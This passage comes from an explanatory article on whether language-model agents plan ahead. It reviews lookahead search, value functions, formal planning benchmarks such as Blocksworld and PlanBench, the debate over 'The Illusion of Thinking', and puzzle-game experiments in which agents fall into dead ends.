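| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

The high rate for greedy choice comes partly from the definition, since a link has to score well to count as a trap. The drop with lookahead is more informative, because the model and the scoring were the same. Beam search fell into traps more often than greedy choice but was more accurate overall, so the trap rate alone doesn't determine how accurate a method is.

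In another experiment, the researchers chose the first link themselves. The methods performed equally well after a correct link, and all of them failed after a trap. The researchers give no figures, but the result suggests that most of the difference between the methods came from the first decision. The failures after a trap are less surprising, since many traps cut the agent off from the answer, so no later choice could have helped.

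### FLARE and the limits of looking ahead

Before each real action, FLARE runs 16 simulations, each up to three actions deep. A language model suggests up to eight actions in each situation, compares the simulated sequences and scores each one as a whole. FLARE then averages these scores for each possible first action, takes the action with the best average and simulates again from the new situation. It never commits to the rest of a sequence, so a poor estimate can do less damage.

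Averaged over four models and two agent designs, accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions, the set Wang and colleagues used for long paths, was 71.8% with FLARE and 59.8% with greedy choice. On the easier WebQSP, FLARE scored 89.9% and greedy choice 78.2%. With one agent design, Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE scored 73.9% on ComplexWebQuestions, while the much stronger GPT-4o using greedy choice scored 68.6%. With the other design, both scored about 58%. For these models, a search program found better actions than the models did when choosing one step at a time.

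A deeper trap can still defeat any fixed amount of lookahead. Wang and colleagues show this themselves in an appendix. If a task has *H* steps and the agent adds up the rewards of the next *k*, there are environments in which it loses at least

*R*max × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋

compared with the best policy, where *R*max is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof puts each reward just beyond the agent's horizon. In a 21-step task, an agent that looks three steps ahead can miss five such rewards, and one that looks seven steps ahead can still miss two.

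Chess programs face the same difficulty, since they usually can't search to the end of the game. They stop at some depth and estimate how good the resulting position is. The better this estimate reflects what will happen later, the less the program has to search. With a perfect estimate, it would only need to compare the positions after each of its legal moves.

### When the score already includes the future

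The Bellman equation, a basic result in the theory of sequential decisions, makes this precise. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total an agent gets by taking action *a* in situation *s* and then acting as well as possible. If *a* pays *r*(*s*, *a*) and leads to situation *s*′, then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. In the example, *Q* is 5 + 0 = 5 for A and 1 + 10 = 11 for B. An agent that picks the action with the highest *Q* takes B. It is still greedy and simulates nothing, but its score already includes the later payment, so the error vanishes. The same holds for tasks of any length, as long as the score is correct at every step.

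The score doesn't have to be perfect either. The totals for A and B differ by 6, so an agent whose estimates are each off by less than 3 will still choose B. When the totals are closer, smaller errors can change the choice.

This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' propositions, because they explicitly don't assume that the score includes future reward. In the greedy case, their proof starts with a ranking of two actions and then places the reward after the lower-ranked one. A score that estimated total return in that environment would have reversed the ranking. The propositions therefore show that greedy choice fails with a short-sighted score, but they can't show that a language model's preferences are short-sighted.

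The chain rule of probability also shows why producing one token at a time doesn't rule out foresight. As Bachmann and Nagarajan note, any distribution over whole sequences is a product of next-token probabilities, including the distribution of sequences that an excellent planner would write. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) connect this to the alternative that LeCun favors. An energy-based model scores whole answers, with lower scores for better ones, and a search then looks for the lowest-scoring answer. Blondel and colleagues show that each such model corresponds to an autoregressive one, through a special case of a "soft" Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum with a smoothed version.

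In this example, suppose a model gives each complete course of action a probability proportional to exp(total payment). The course that starts with B has a weight of exp(11), and the one that starts with A has a weight of exp(5). The model therefore has about a 99.8% chance of choosing B first, even though it produces one action at a time and A pays more at first. But this correspondence guarantees only that a next-token function with the right probabilities exists. It doesn't show that training will find that function or that a network of practical size can compute it.

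### Does training produce such a score?

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a simple task in which ordinary training doesn't teach the model to plan ahead. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. The only hard part is choosing the first move, which requires following the paths outward or tracing back from the goal. After that, each point has only one next point.

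During training, the model learns to predict each next point while seeing the correct beginning of the answer. It can therefore get almost every point right by looking up what follows the previous one, and this shortcut leaves it too little information to learn the first move. Both of the network designs tested failed on new examples of the same kind. In some settings, the problem went away when the model was trained to predict several future points without seeing the correct beginning. A model can therefore learn to predict most of a sequence well and still learn too little about the one choice that needs foresight.

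Reinforcement learning gives the model a different signal, because it can reward an early action for a much later success. Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that this helps. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, an agent using the *ReAct* loop succeeded on 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's search, a difference of less than one task among the 200 tested. Wang and colleagues say this policy has partial lookahead, and describe reinforcement learning as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters.

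A reasoning model could also work out the score when it needs it. Before choosing between A and B, it can write that A gives a reward of 5 and then nothing, that B gives 1 and then 10, and that B is therefore better. It writes this one token at a time, but the action it chooses depends on a comparison of futures. Treating all written reasoning as greedy choice rules this out by definition. LeCun objected in the same interview that a model does a constant amount of computation per token, whether a question is easy or hard. But a model that writes a longer trace for a harder question does more computation in total. Only evidence from actual agents can show whether traces contain such comparisons, whether the comparisons determine the action, and how often current agents still reach dead ends.

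Good choices alone don't show whether an agent is planning, because the same score could come from training or from lookahead. A counterfactual test, like unlocking the door in the corridor, would help distinguish them. For example, the agent could be told before it chooses that B's later payment has dropped from 10 to 2, making B worth only 3 in total. An agent that works out the totals will switch to A, while one that relies on a value stored in training will keep choosing B.

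## Tests on formal planning problems

Theory does not settle whether a language model can work out a long sequence of actions, but researchers can test this on problems with exact rules. Automated planning, an old branch of artificial intelligence, has many such problems, as well as planning programs to compare the models with. The model usually reads a complete description of the world and writes the whole plan at once. A good score therefore shows that it can write a valid plan when asked, which answers only the first of the four questions about planning.

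### Three blocks and a hand

Blocksworld, the best-known test problem, has a table, some lettered blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, while B stands by itself on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. The starting state here has six: C is on A, A is on the table, B is on the table, nothing is on C, nothing is on B, and the hand is empty. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the four possible actions: pick up (from the table), put down, stack and unstack. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. For unstacking C from A, they are:

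| | Facts |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | C is on A; nothing is on C; the hand is empty |
| Adds | The hand holds C; nothing is on A |
| Deletes | C is on A; nothing is on C; the hand is empty |

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, give the standard definition. An action *a* is applicable in state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

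which is the old state without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing every goal fact.

The shortest plan for the three blocks has six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly because it is hard for an agent that works on one goal at a time. Such an agent may start by stacking B on C, which achieves half the goal in two actions. But A is now at the bottom of the pile, so the agent has to take the pile apart and needs ten actions in total. It can always recover, since every move in Blocksworld is reversible.

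A validator is a program that checks a plan by carrying it out on the formal description. Starting from the initial state, it checks that each action's preconditions hold, then updates the facts. A plan that begins with "pick up A" fails immediately, because C is on top of A. If every action passes, the validator checks whether the goal has been met. It accepts any valid plan, including one nobody anticipated.

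Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, and ten blocks in about 59 million. Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which both planning programs and language models can read.

### The case that language models can't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, became the best-known critic of claims that language models plan. In his view, a model does "approximate retrieval", producing something close to the plans in its training text without working out whether the steps fit together. An itinerary from such a model would look right, but the second train might leave before the first arrives.

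His group built a set of tests called PlanBench, which includes 600 Blocksworld tasks. These are small, with at most five blocks each, and all can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved about 34% of them.

The group also created Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure as Blocksworld but different words. "Unstack C from A" becomes "feast C from A", and its preconditions become "C craves A", "province C" and "harmony". The new words make no difference to a planning program, but GPT-4's score dropped to about 4%. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but weaker evidence that it did no reasoning about consequences, since people would also find provinces and cravings harder to track than blocks.

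Kambhampati still saw a role for language models in planning. He proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a model generates a plan and an external verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the verifier can return the error and the model tries again. As long as the verifier is correct, the system never accepts an invalid plan, however poor the model's plans are. It may still fail to find a valid plan when one exists.

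In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Kambhampati's group tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, where "LRM" stands for "large reasoning model". o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld tasks, as The Decoder reported, compared with about 63% for the best earlier model. It scored about 53% on Mystery Blocksworld and about 24% on Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps.

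The group also tested o1-preview on Sokoban, a game in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved about 10% to 12% of the puzzles by itself and about 43% in an LLM-Modulo system. So by the end of 2024, the claim that models couldn't plan no longer held for small Blocksworld problems but still looked reasonable for long or unfamiliar ones.

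### Models that match the planning programs

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test. It uses 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains (types of problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked every plan.

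The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Of these programs, Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks, solved the most tasks, with 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model added in a later version of the study, solved 245. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the 204 solved by LAMA, a widely used older planner. GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised names |
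|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rebuild towers) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (paint a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (run an elevator) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collect samples and send data) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (push boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
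| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The totals don't show the large differences between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost twice as many sandwich tasks as Scorpion Maidu but only about half as many rover tasks. It also did worse on Sokoban, where a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps for the elevator problem. By LeCun's formula, an error rate of 1% per step would make a valid plan that long almost impossible.

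In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names of actions, objects and facts. GPT-5 fell from 205 solved tasks to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. In its reasoning traces, Gemini often recognized a problem from its structure alone, which may explain its smaller drop. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains.

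Gemini's count of solved tasks fell from 141 to 134 in the four domains it didn't recognize and from 104 to 97 in the four it did, a net loss of seven in each group. If recognition were the main reason for its success, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize. Recalling a known problem therefore can't explain most of the result, although the model may still have learned methods that work across many domains.

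Names mattered much more to an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B from 2024. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested it on 40 small Blocksworld tasks, renaming more and more of the facts and actions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% (27 tasks) with the ordinary names to 40% (16 tasks) with none of them. Renaming changes neither the possible moves nor the length of the shortest plan, so the drop can't come from harder planning. The model attempted every task but wrote more malformed or impossible actions after the renaming. The study confirms that meaningful names can help, but with one model and so few tasks, it can't show how much they help newer models.

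Corrêa and colleagues also point out that the models need far more computing resources than the planning programs, which typically take seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The comparison accepted any valid plan, however long. Programs that guarantee the shortest plan still have a clear advantage when length matters.

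*Plan-Bench* (2026), which is separate from the older PlanBench, tests Gemini 3.1 Pro and somewhat newer models on visual tasks instead of formal descriptions. On its multi-step planning questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.9%. A model that does very well with PDDL can therefore do much worse with images, though a wrong answer may come from misreading the picture rather than from poor planning.

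### Search or recipe

A model can produce a long valid plan without searching through alternatives if it knows a method that always works. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block, so 100 blocks need no more than 400 actions. The method wastes moves when part of a tower is already correct, but it produces the shortest plan for the Sussman anomaly.

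In the similar Spanner domain, paths run one way, so a worker who walks past a spanner can't go back for it. LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 tasks, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45. These tasks can be solved with a simple rule, "pick up every spanner you pass", which a model could get from common sense. Collecting the spanners is a preparatory action, but success doesn't show that the model predicted what would happen without them.

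A test that requires the shortest plan makes such shortcuts less useful. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig certain target blocks out of their towers and stack them into a new one. In the main version, each tower contained at most one target, and the bottom target was already on the table. The shortest plan then has

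2 × (number of blocks on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

actions. With three targets and five blocks on top of them, that makes 14. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets, while LAMA began to fail or produce longer plans at about 25. When the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract graphs with no mention of blocks or towers, the model still found shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 targets.

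These problems have the same structure as the path-finding task that the small networks trained by Bachmann and Nagarajan could not solve. The table corresponds to the central point and each tower to a path, and the model has to work out which path contains the target. A large model that reasons before answering can evidently do this.

But there is a recipe here too: take each target in order, clear whatever is on top of it and move it to the new tower. Since no tower holds two targets, this gives the shortest plan without any comparison of alternatives. In another version, each tower held two targets, so digging out one could affect the other. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58% of the problems, but it found the shortest plan in only 10%, compared with 21% in the main version. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. (The 21% is hard to reconcile with Bohnet and colleagues'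 statement that the model's successful plans in the main version were always as short as possible.)

The drop suggests that the model had learned a good strategy for independent targets and fell back on a less efficient one when the targets interacted. The model had to apply its strategy to a new arrangement of hundreds of blocks and track the result, which takes more than reciting a memorized sequence, but it did not show a general ability to find the best plan.

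### Counting errors and impossible actions

Models have done worse on some much simpler puzzles. Monti and colleagues' SokoBench consists of Sokoban corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B did reasonably well on short corridors, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

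The researchers interpret this as a limit on planning ahead, but their analysis suggests that most of the errors were in counting. A corridor requires no decisions, yet a model that miscounts a row of 60 squares will write the wrong number of moves even if its plan is otherwise correct. An agent that moved one square at a time and observed the result wouldn't need to count the squares.

A second experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini could describe the corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a planning program, but this improved its results only modestly. It made just seven syntax errors in about 320 runs, so the program nearly always received a problem it could solve. However, the model often gave the wrong length for the corridor, so the program solved the wrong problem.

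Kokel and colleagues designed ACPBench Hard to separate planning into smaller skills. It has 1,040 questions from 13 domains, divided equally among eight types. The results for two of the stronger models were:

| Question | o1-preview | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts will this action change? | 89% | 79% |
| Which action brings the goal one step closer? | 80% | 78% |
| Which fact can never become true? | 66% | 68% |
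| Which fact must become true in every plan? | 56% | 49% |
| Which steps can this plan do without? | 46% | 5% |
| Which actions are possible now? | 44% | 0% |
| Which step of this plan is the first to fail? | 26% | 70% |
| Which action can never become possible? | 12% | 13% |

GPT-oss-120B usually picked an action that brought the goal closer but never managed to list all the available actions. These results are compatible because choosing well doesn't require a complete list of the alternatives. It might only require recognizing a promising move, as a chess player does. The scoring also gave no credit for a list with one missing action. When o1-preview failed to identify the first faulty step in a plan, it was off by just one position 86% of the time.

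The low scores for reasoning models call for some caution because Kokel and colleagues limited most answers to 1,000 tokens, and those of the GPT-oss models to 4,000. DeepSeek-R1, which often writes much longer reasoning, scored only 5% on listing the possible actions, and it may have run out of tokens before it reached an answer. All 15 models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026.

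The questions about what can never happen matter most for agents, because an agent needs to recognize when an action will put the goal out of reach. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 questions to small open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They analyzed which questions the models tended to get right together and found two separate abilities: working out the immediate effects of an action, and working out what the agent could eventually reach or had to pass through on the way.

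In the best-fitting statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances of success at each of the two abilities. A language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second gets the question right 18% of the time, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Bigger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second. Letting the models keep files of the states they had visited and the dead ends they had found made little difference. Corrêa and colleagues didn't measure the two abilities separately, but their results suggest that much larger models have improved at both.

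### The 8-puzzle, all at once and one move at a time

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered sliding tiles and one gap. It has 181,440 solvable positions, and none needs more than 31 moves. A small program can solve it quickly, but a player often has to move a correctly placed tile out of the way and bring it back later.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 of these puzzles to solve without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, but even with examples of how to search, it solved only 30% in one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with any of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Those two models failed mostly by making illegal moves, such as sliding a tile that wasn't next to the gap.

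The researchers then let the models continue from the last valid position up to three more times, telling them what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution needed. GPT-5-Thinking now solved 68% of the puzzles, though its successful runs took 24 minutes and 49 moves on average, when 21 would have been enough.

In the last experiment, each model chose one move at a time. It received the current board, a list of the legal moves and its previous move. A program then carried out its choice. This removed illegal moves, which had been the most common error, but none of the models solved any puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which counted as a failure. GPT-5-mini usually kept making legal moves until it reached the 50-move limit.

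A model that plans well should manage this, since it could work out a full solution from each position and make the first move. But the setup made this harder because the model had no record of the game beyond its last move, so it couldn't carry a plan from one call to the next. It could easily undo its own progress if it came up with a different solution each time. An agent that keeps its transcript has the earlier positions and any plan it wrote down, so this experiment probably makes such agents look worse than they are. It still shows that a model that can sometimes write out an entire solution may fail when it has to choose the same moves one by one.

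GPT-5 did far better in Corrêa and colleagues' test than these results suggest. One possible reason is that many of the competition domains can be solved by following a reliable procedure, while moves in the 8-puzzle interact more. The prompts and model settings also differed, so the comparison can't show whether this is the reason.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely discussed study of such failures is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four types of puzzle and made each one gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing, in which a small boat must carry several pairs of people across without breaking rules about who may be together.

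On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both types failed completely on the largest. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, though they still had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

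Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). His first objection was that the full solutions were too long for the models to write out. A tower of *n* disks needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At about ten tokens per move, the list for fifteen disks is about five times as long as the models' 64,000-token output limit. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the solution, the models wrote one without difficulty.

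His second objection was that some of the river crossings were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, but the study counted it as a failure when models didn't solve these puzzles. That scoring was wrong, and those results should be ignored.

The objection about length explains only part of the rest. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was already close to zero at ten disks, even though a bare list of the moves fits easily into 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually solve a five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs that can be solved in 11. The researchers suggested that the model had probably seen far fewer examples of this puzzle in training, which fits Kambhampati's account of retrieval.

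The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of lookahead, because a simple rule gives the next move at every point. A model that writes out hundreds of moves correctly may just be applying the rule, and one that makes a mistake may have lost its place. Lawsen's program is poor evidence of lookahead too, since many textbooks contain it.

The finding that models give up as problems get harder doesn't seem to generalize either. Monti and colleagues found that reasoning kept getting longer as the Sokoban corridors did, and that none of the three models gave up early. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes the Apple results to a training quirk in now-obsolete models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he says that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem.

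### What is left of the claim

Reasoning models can now write valid plans with hundreds of steps for new problems, and the best of them solve about as many problems as specialized programs. The claim that language models can't plan is therefore no longer true of what they can produce, and Corrêa and colleagues consider the question close to settled. Models still fail on some problems, but many of these failures come from older or smaller models, and some have more to do with counting or spatial reasoning than with planning.

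Kambhampati accepts that the models often succeed and now objects mainly to how people explain that success. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine. He still thinks that models mostly do something between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. In his view, their reasoning text helps them retrieve an answer but doesn't describe how they reached it. He also points out that ordinary software often guides the most successful systems and checks their output, much as in his LLM-Modulo proposal.

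His group also has an explanation for the improvement. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models as a version of the same loop, with the verifier checking answers during training. Afterwards, the model can often produce a correct answer without the verifier. The group calls this "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters".

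This is a plausible account of how the models improved, but it doesn't show that they aren't planning. Training with a verifier could teach a model a collection of recipes for particular domains, or a general method for simulating actions and comparing the results. These models probably have some of each, since recipes wouldn't easily explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on disguised domains that it didn't recognize, and a fully general method wouldn't easily explain Gemini 3 Pro's longer plans for interacting targets.

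Kambhampati expects models to have an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps they can follow, which depends on their training. This prediction could distinguish a general method from a learned pattern. A model using a general method should get gradually worse as problems get longer, mostly because of slips, whereas one using a learned pattern should fail more abruptly outside the range it trained on. Testing this properly would require knowing what was in the training data, which the companies behind the strongest models don't disclose.

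### From writing a plan to acting on one

A model can write a valid plan without looking further ahead than the next action. Suppose it keeps a description of the blocks in its reasoning and follows a rule: if there is any pile other than the goal tower it is building, move the top block of that pile to the table; otherwise, add the next block to the goal tower. After each step, it writes down the action and updates the description. The finished plan might have perhaps 400 steps, but the model chose each one by reacting to the current situation. Pengi, the video-game program that acted without plans, could have produced a plan in the same way if it had been able to simulate the game.

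A list of actions may become a plan in the full sense if the agent then uses it to decide what to do. In most formal tests, nobody carries out the actions, so the model never has to decide whether to follow its list, change it or ignore it.

A PDDL file lists every object, action and effect, which also removes much of what makes planning difficult for an agent. An agent repairing software has to find out which files matter, can't be sure what a command will do, and may discover halfway through that the bug is somewhere else. Even an agent that is excellent at Blocksworld might do better to improvise here. An agent could also fail formal tests and still do well in practice, since it can look again if it miscounts the squares in a corridor, or write a program to solve an 8-puzzle that it can't solve in its reasoning.

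A small change would make the three-block problem a test of planning in action. The agent would carry out the six steps itself, one at a time, and after it put C on the table, the experimenter would place a new block D on top of B. The agent could then no longer pick up B, which is the next step of its plan. An agent that follows the list blindly would try anyway, while one that understands the purpose of the step would move D out of the way and continue. However, an agent with no plan might also move D by following the rule "clear the block, then move it."

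## Puzzles in which a tempting move leads to a dead end

An agent without a plan can get past the surprise block, wasting a few moves at worst, because every move in Blocksworld can be undone. A task distinguishes planning from improvising more clearly when some moves are permanent and a move that makes the goal unreachable looks like a good one.

Sokoban is the classic example. The worker can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner can't be moved out. In the room below, `#` is a wall, `@` is the worker, `$` is the box and `o` is the square where the box has to go.

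```
########
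##     #
# $@   #
#      #
#o     #
########
```

The box is three squares from its goal, counting along rows and columns. The worker is standing to its right and can immediately push it left, which brings it within two squares of the goal. After that push, the box has a wall above it and another to its left. To push it down, the worker would have to stand inside the wall above, so the puzzle can no longer be solved, although the worker can keep walking around the room indefinitely.

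The correct start is to walk around to the square above the box and push it down. This also brings the box within two squares of the goal, but it takes more steps. An agent that judges moves by the box's distance from the goal and prefers fewer steps will push left, while one that considers the next push will not. The two agents may have made the same moves before this point. Wang and colleagues' knowledge graphs contained similar traps, but the SokoBench corridors offered no such choice.

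An agent can pass this test without looking ahead, by following the rule "never push a box into a corner". An agent that fails may have planned ahead but misread the board, or not known that boxes can't be pulled.

### LongPuzzleBench

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 114 levels of six puzzle games in September 2026. The agents worked from screenshots and played by clicking, dragging and pressing keys, without being told the rules. The researchers grouped the levels into 16 objectives, each one game at one difficulty. Most objectives had three to ten levels, which the agent had to clear in order within an hour. The game gave no warning when a level became unsolvable, so the agent had to work this out and press the restart button.

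GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed 15 of the 16 objectives. It scored 91.7% rather than 93.75% because the scoring gives each game equal weight. GPT-6 Sol scored 82.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71.1%. The other seven general-purpose models scored between 33.9% and 56.7%, and none of them completed an objective harder than Medium. One human player completed all 16.

Bolt Unscrew Hard, which has eight levels, was the only objective that no agent completed. Astra cleared three levels. In a second setting, agents could also write and run code, for example to search for a solution, but none cleared more than four.

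Only two of the games, Bolt Unscrew and Nut and Bolt, have dead ends, and they account for seven of the 16 objectives. In the other four, a bad move wastes time but never makes the level unsolvable. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent avoids dead ends.

The games without dead ends can still expose greedy play. In Maze Paint, the player has to paint every square by sliding across it. Towards the end, reaching the last squares usually means crossing painted ones, so few moves paint anything new. In failed attempts, 30% of the moves made over the last fifth of the board exactly repeated an earlier position, compared with 6% in successful attempts. An agent that only looks for visible progress might well go in circles like this when no move offers any. The failed attempts may have involved harder levels, though, and the strongest models rarely repeated positions.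 Astra did so on only about 1% of moves.

### How an agent loses a level of Bolt Unscrew

In Bolt Unscrew, screws hold a pile of boards in place. To take out a screw, the player must put it in an empty hole, and a board comes off once no screws hold it. Removing boards can open up new holes, while a move that frees nothing uses one up. When no holes are left, no screw can move and the player loses the level.

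The first Hard level has 24 boards and a known solution of 16 moves. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.6 models, an agent started as well as the solution, removing four boards in three moves and keeping two holes free. The solution's fourth move frees three more boards and opens another hole. The agent instead filled its last two holes and got stuck with 20 boards attached. It did the same in 10 of 12 retries.

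When an agent had one free hole left, it filled the hole on 55 of 73 moves, which lost the level. The researchers conclude that agents judge a move by the visible progress it makes rather than the options it leaves.

The agents' stated reasons complicate this conclusion. In 28 of the 55 fatal moves, the agent had written that the move would release a board. This count is approximate because it comes from a keyword search. If the agent meant what it wrote, it was looking one move ahead but predicted the result incorrectly. If the board had come off, the move might have been good. These 28 cases could be errors in reading the picture or understanding the game, which better foresight wouldn't necessarily have prevented. In the other 27, the agent could have been ignoring the future, but it may also have made predictions without writing them down.

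### Telling the agent that the board is lost

An agent that falls into a dead end may also fail to notice it. Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 lost positions from Bolt Unscrew Hard and let it play on for five minutes in three versions of the test. In the first, they gave it no hint. In the second, they told it that the puzzle could not be completed through normal play and that recovery was required. In the third, they also named the restart button.

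| Out of 24 runs | No hint | Told the board is lost | Also told about the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted promptly | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| Got back to a playable board | 8 | 23 | 22 |
| Blamed a missed click | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Cleared the level | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a lost board, the game rejects every move, which looks the same as a badly aimed click. In two thirds of the runs without a hint, the agent assumed it had misclicked and tried other targets. That is a sensible first guess, since buttons in ordinary software don't usually stop working because of something the user did much earlier. With the hint, the agent didn't have to guess the cause, and because the hint mentioned recovery, the agent also had most of the solution.

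In a smaller follow-up without hints, GPT-5.6 Terra recovered from five of six lost positions and GPT-5.6 Luna from none. In Nut and Bolt, none of the three models recovered in any of 27 trials, even when told the board was lost.

*BAGEN* (2026) reports a similar delay in Sokoban and other tasks. In runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget. These predictions weren't necessarily all mistakes, because some of the runs may still have been winnable at that point.

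Restarting didn't help much either. Of the 45 runs in which Sol got back to a playable board after a hint, 34 reached a new dead end, typically about two minutes later. To test whether memory would help, the researchers started agents on a fresh board after a failure and either erased the record of the failed attempt, kept it, or replaced it with the agent's own summary of what had gone wrong. None of the 126 retries cleared the level. In the main set of 72, which used Sol, 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before.

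The agent's summaries suggest why. In all 24, it blamed the failure on clicks that hadn't registered or on missing screenshots, and it never mentioned running out of holes. In 15, it recommended continuing with the plan that had just failed. However, the record it was summarizing often stopped before the final position.

No levels were completed, but the time limit may be partly responsible, because each retry lasted at most five minutes. In the experiment with lost positions, no run took more than 24 actions in that time. The known solution to the first Hard level needs about 32 clicks, assuming each move takes one click for the screw and one for the hole, so even an agent that restarted with a perfect plan might have run out of time. But the time limit doesn't explain why 79% of retries had already recreated the old dead end.

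Some of the failures occurred because the agent didn't know the rules. When Sol received a card stating each game's rules, the share of rules it could state correctly by the end rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 16 sessions, the agent could state every rule correctly by the end, yet it left levels unsolved in 7 of them. Knowing the rules therefore isn't enough to solve the puzzles. The experiment covered all six games, so it doesn't show how many dead ends the card prevented.

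### One human player and three older models

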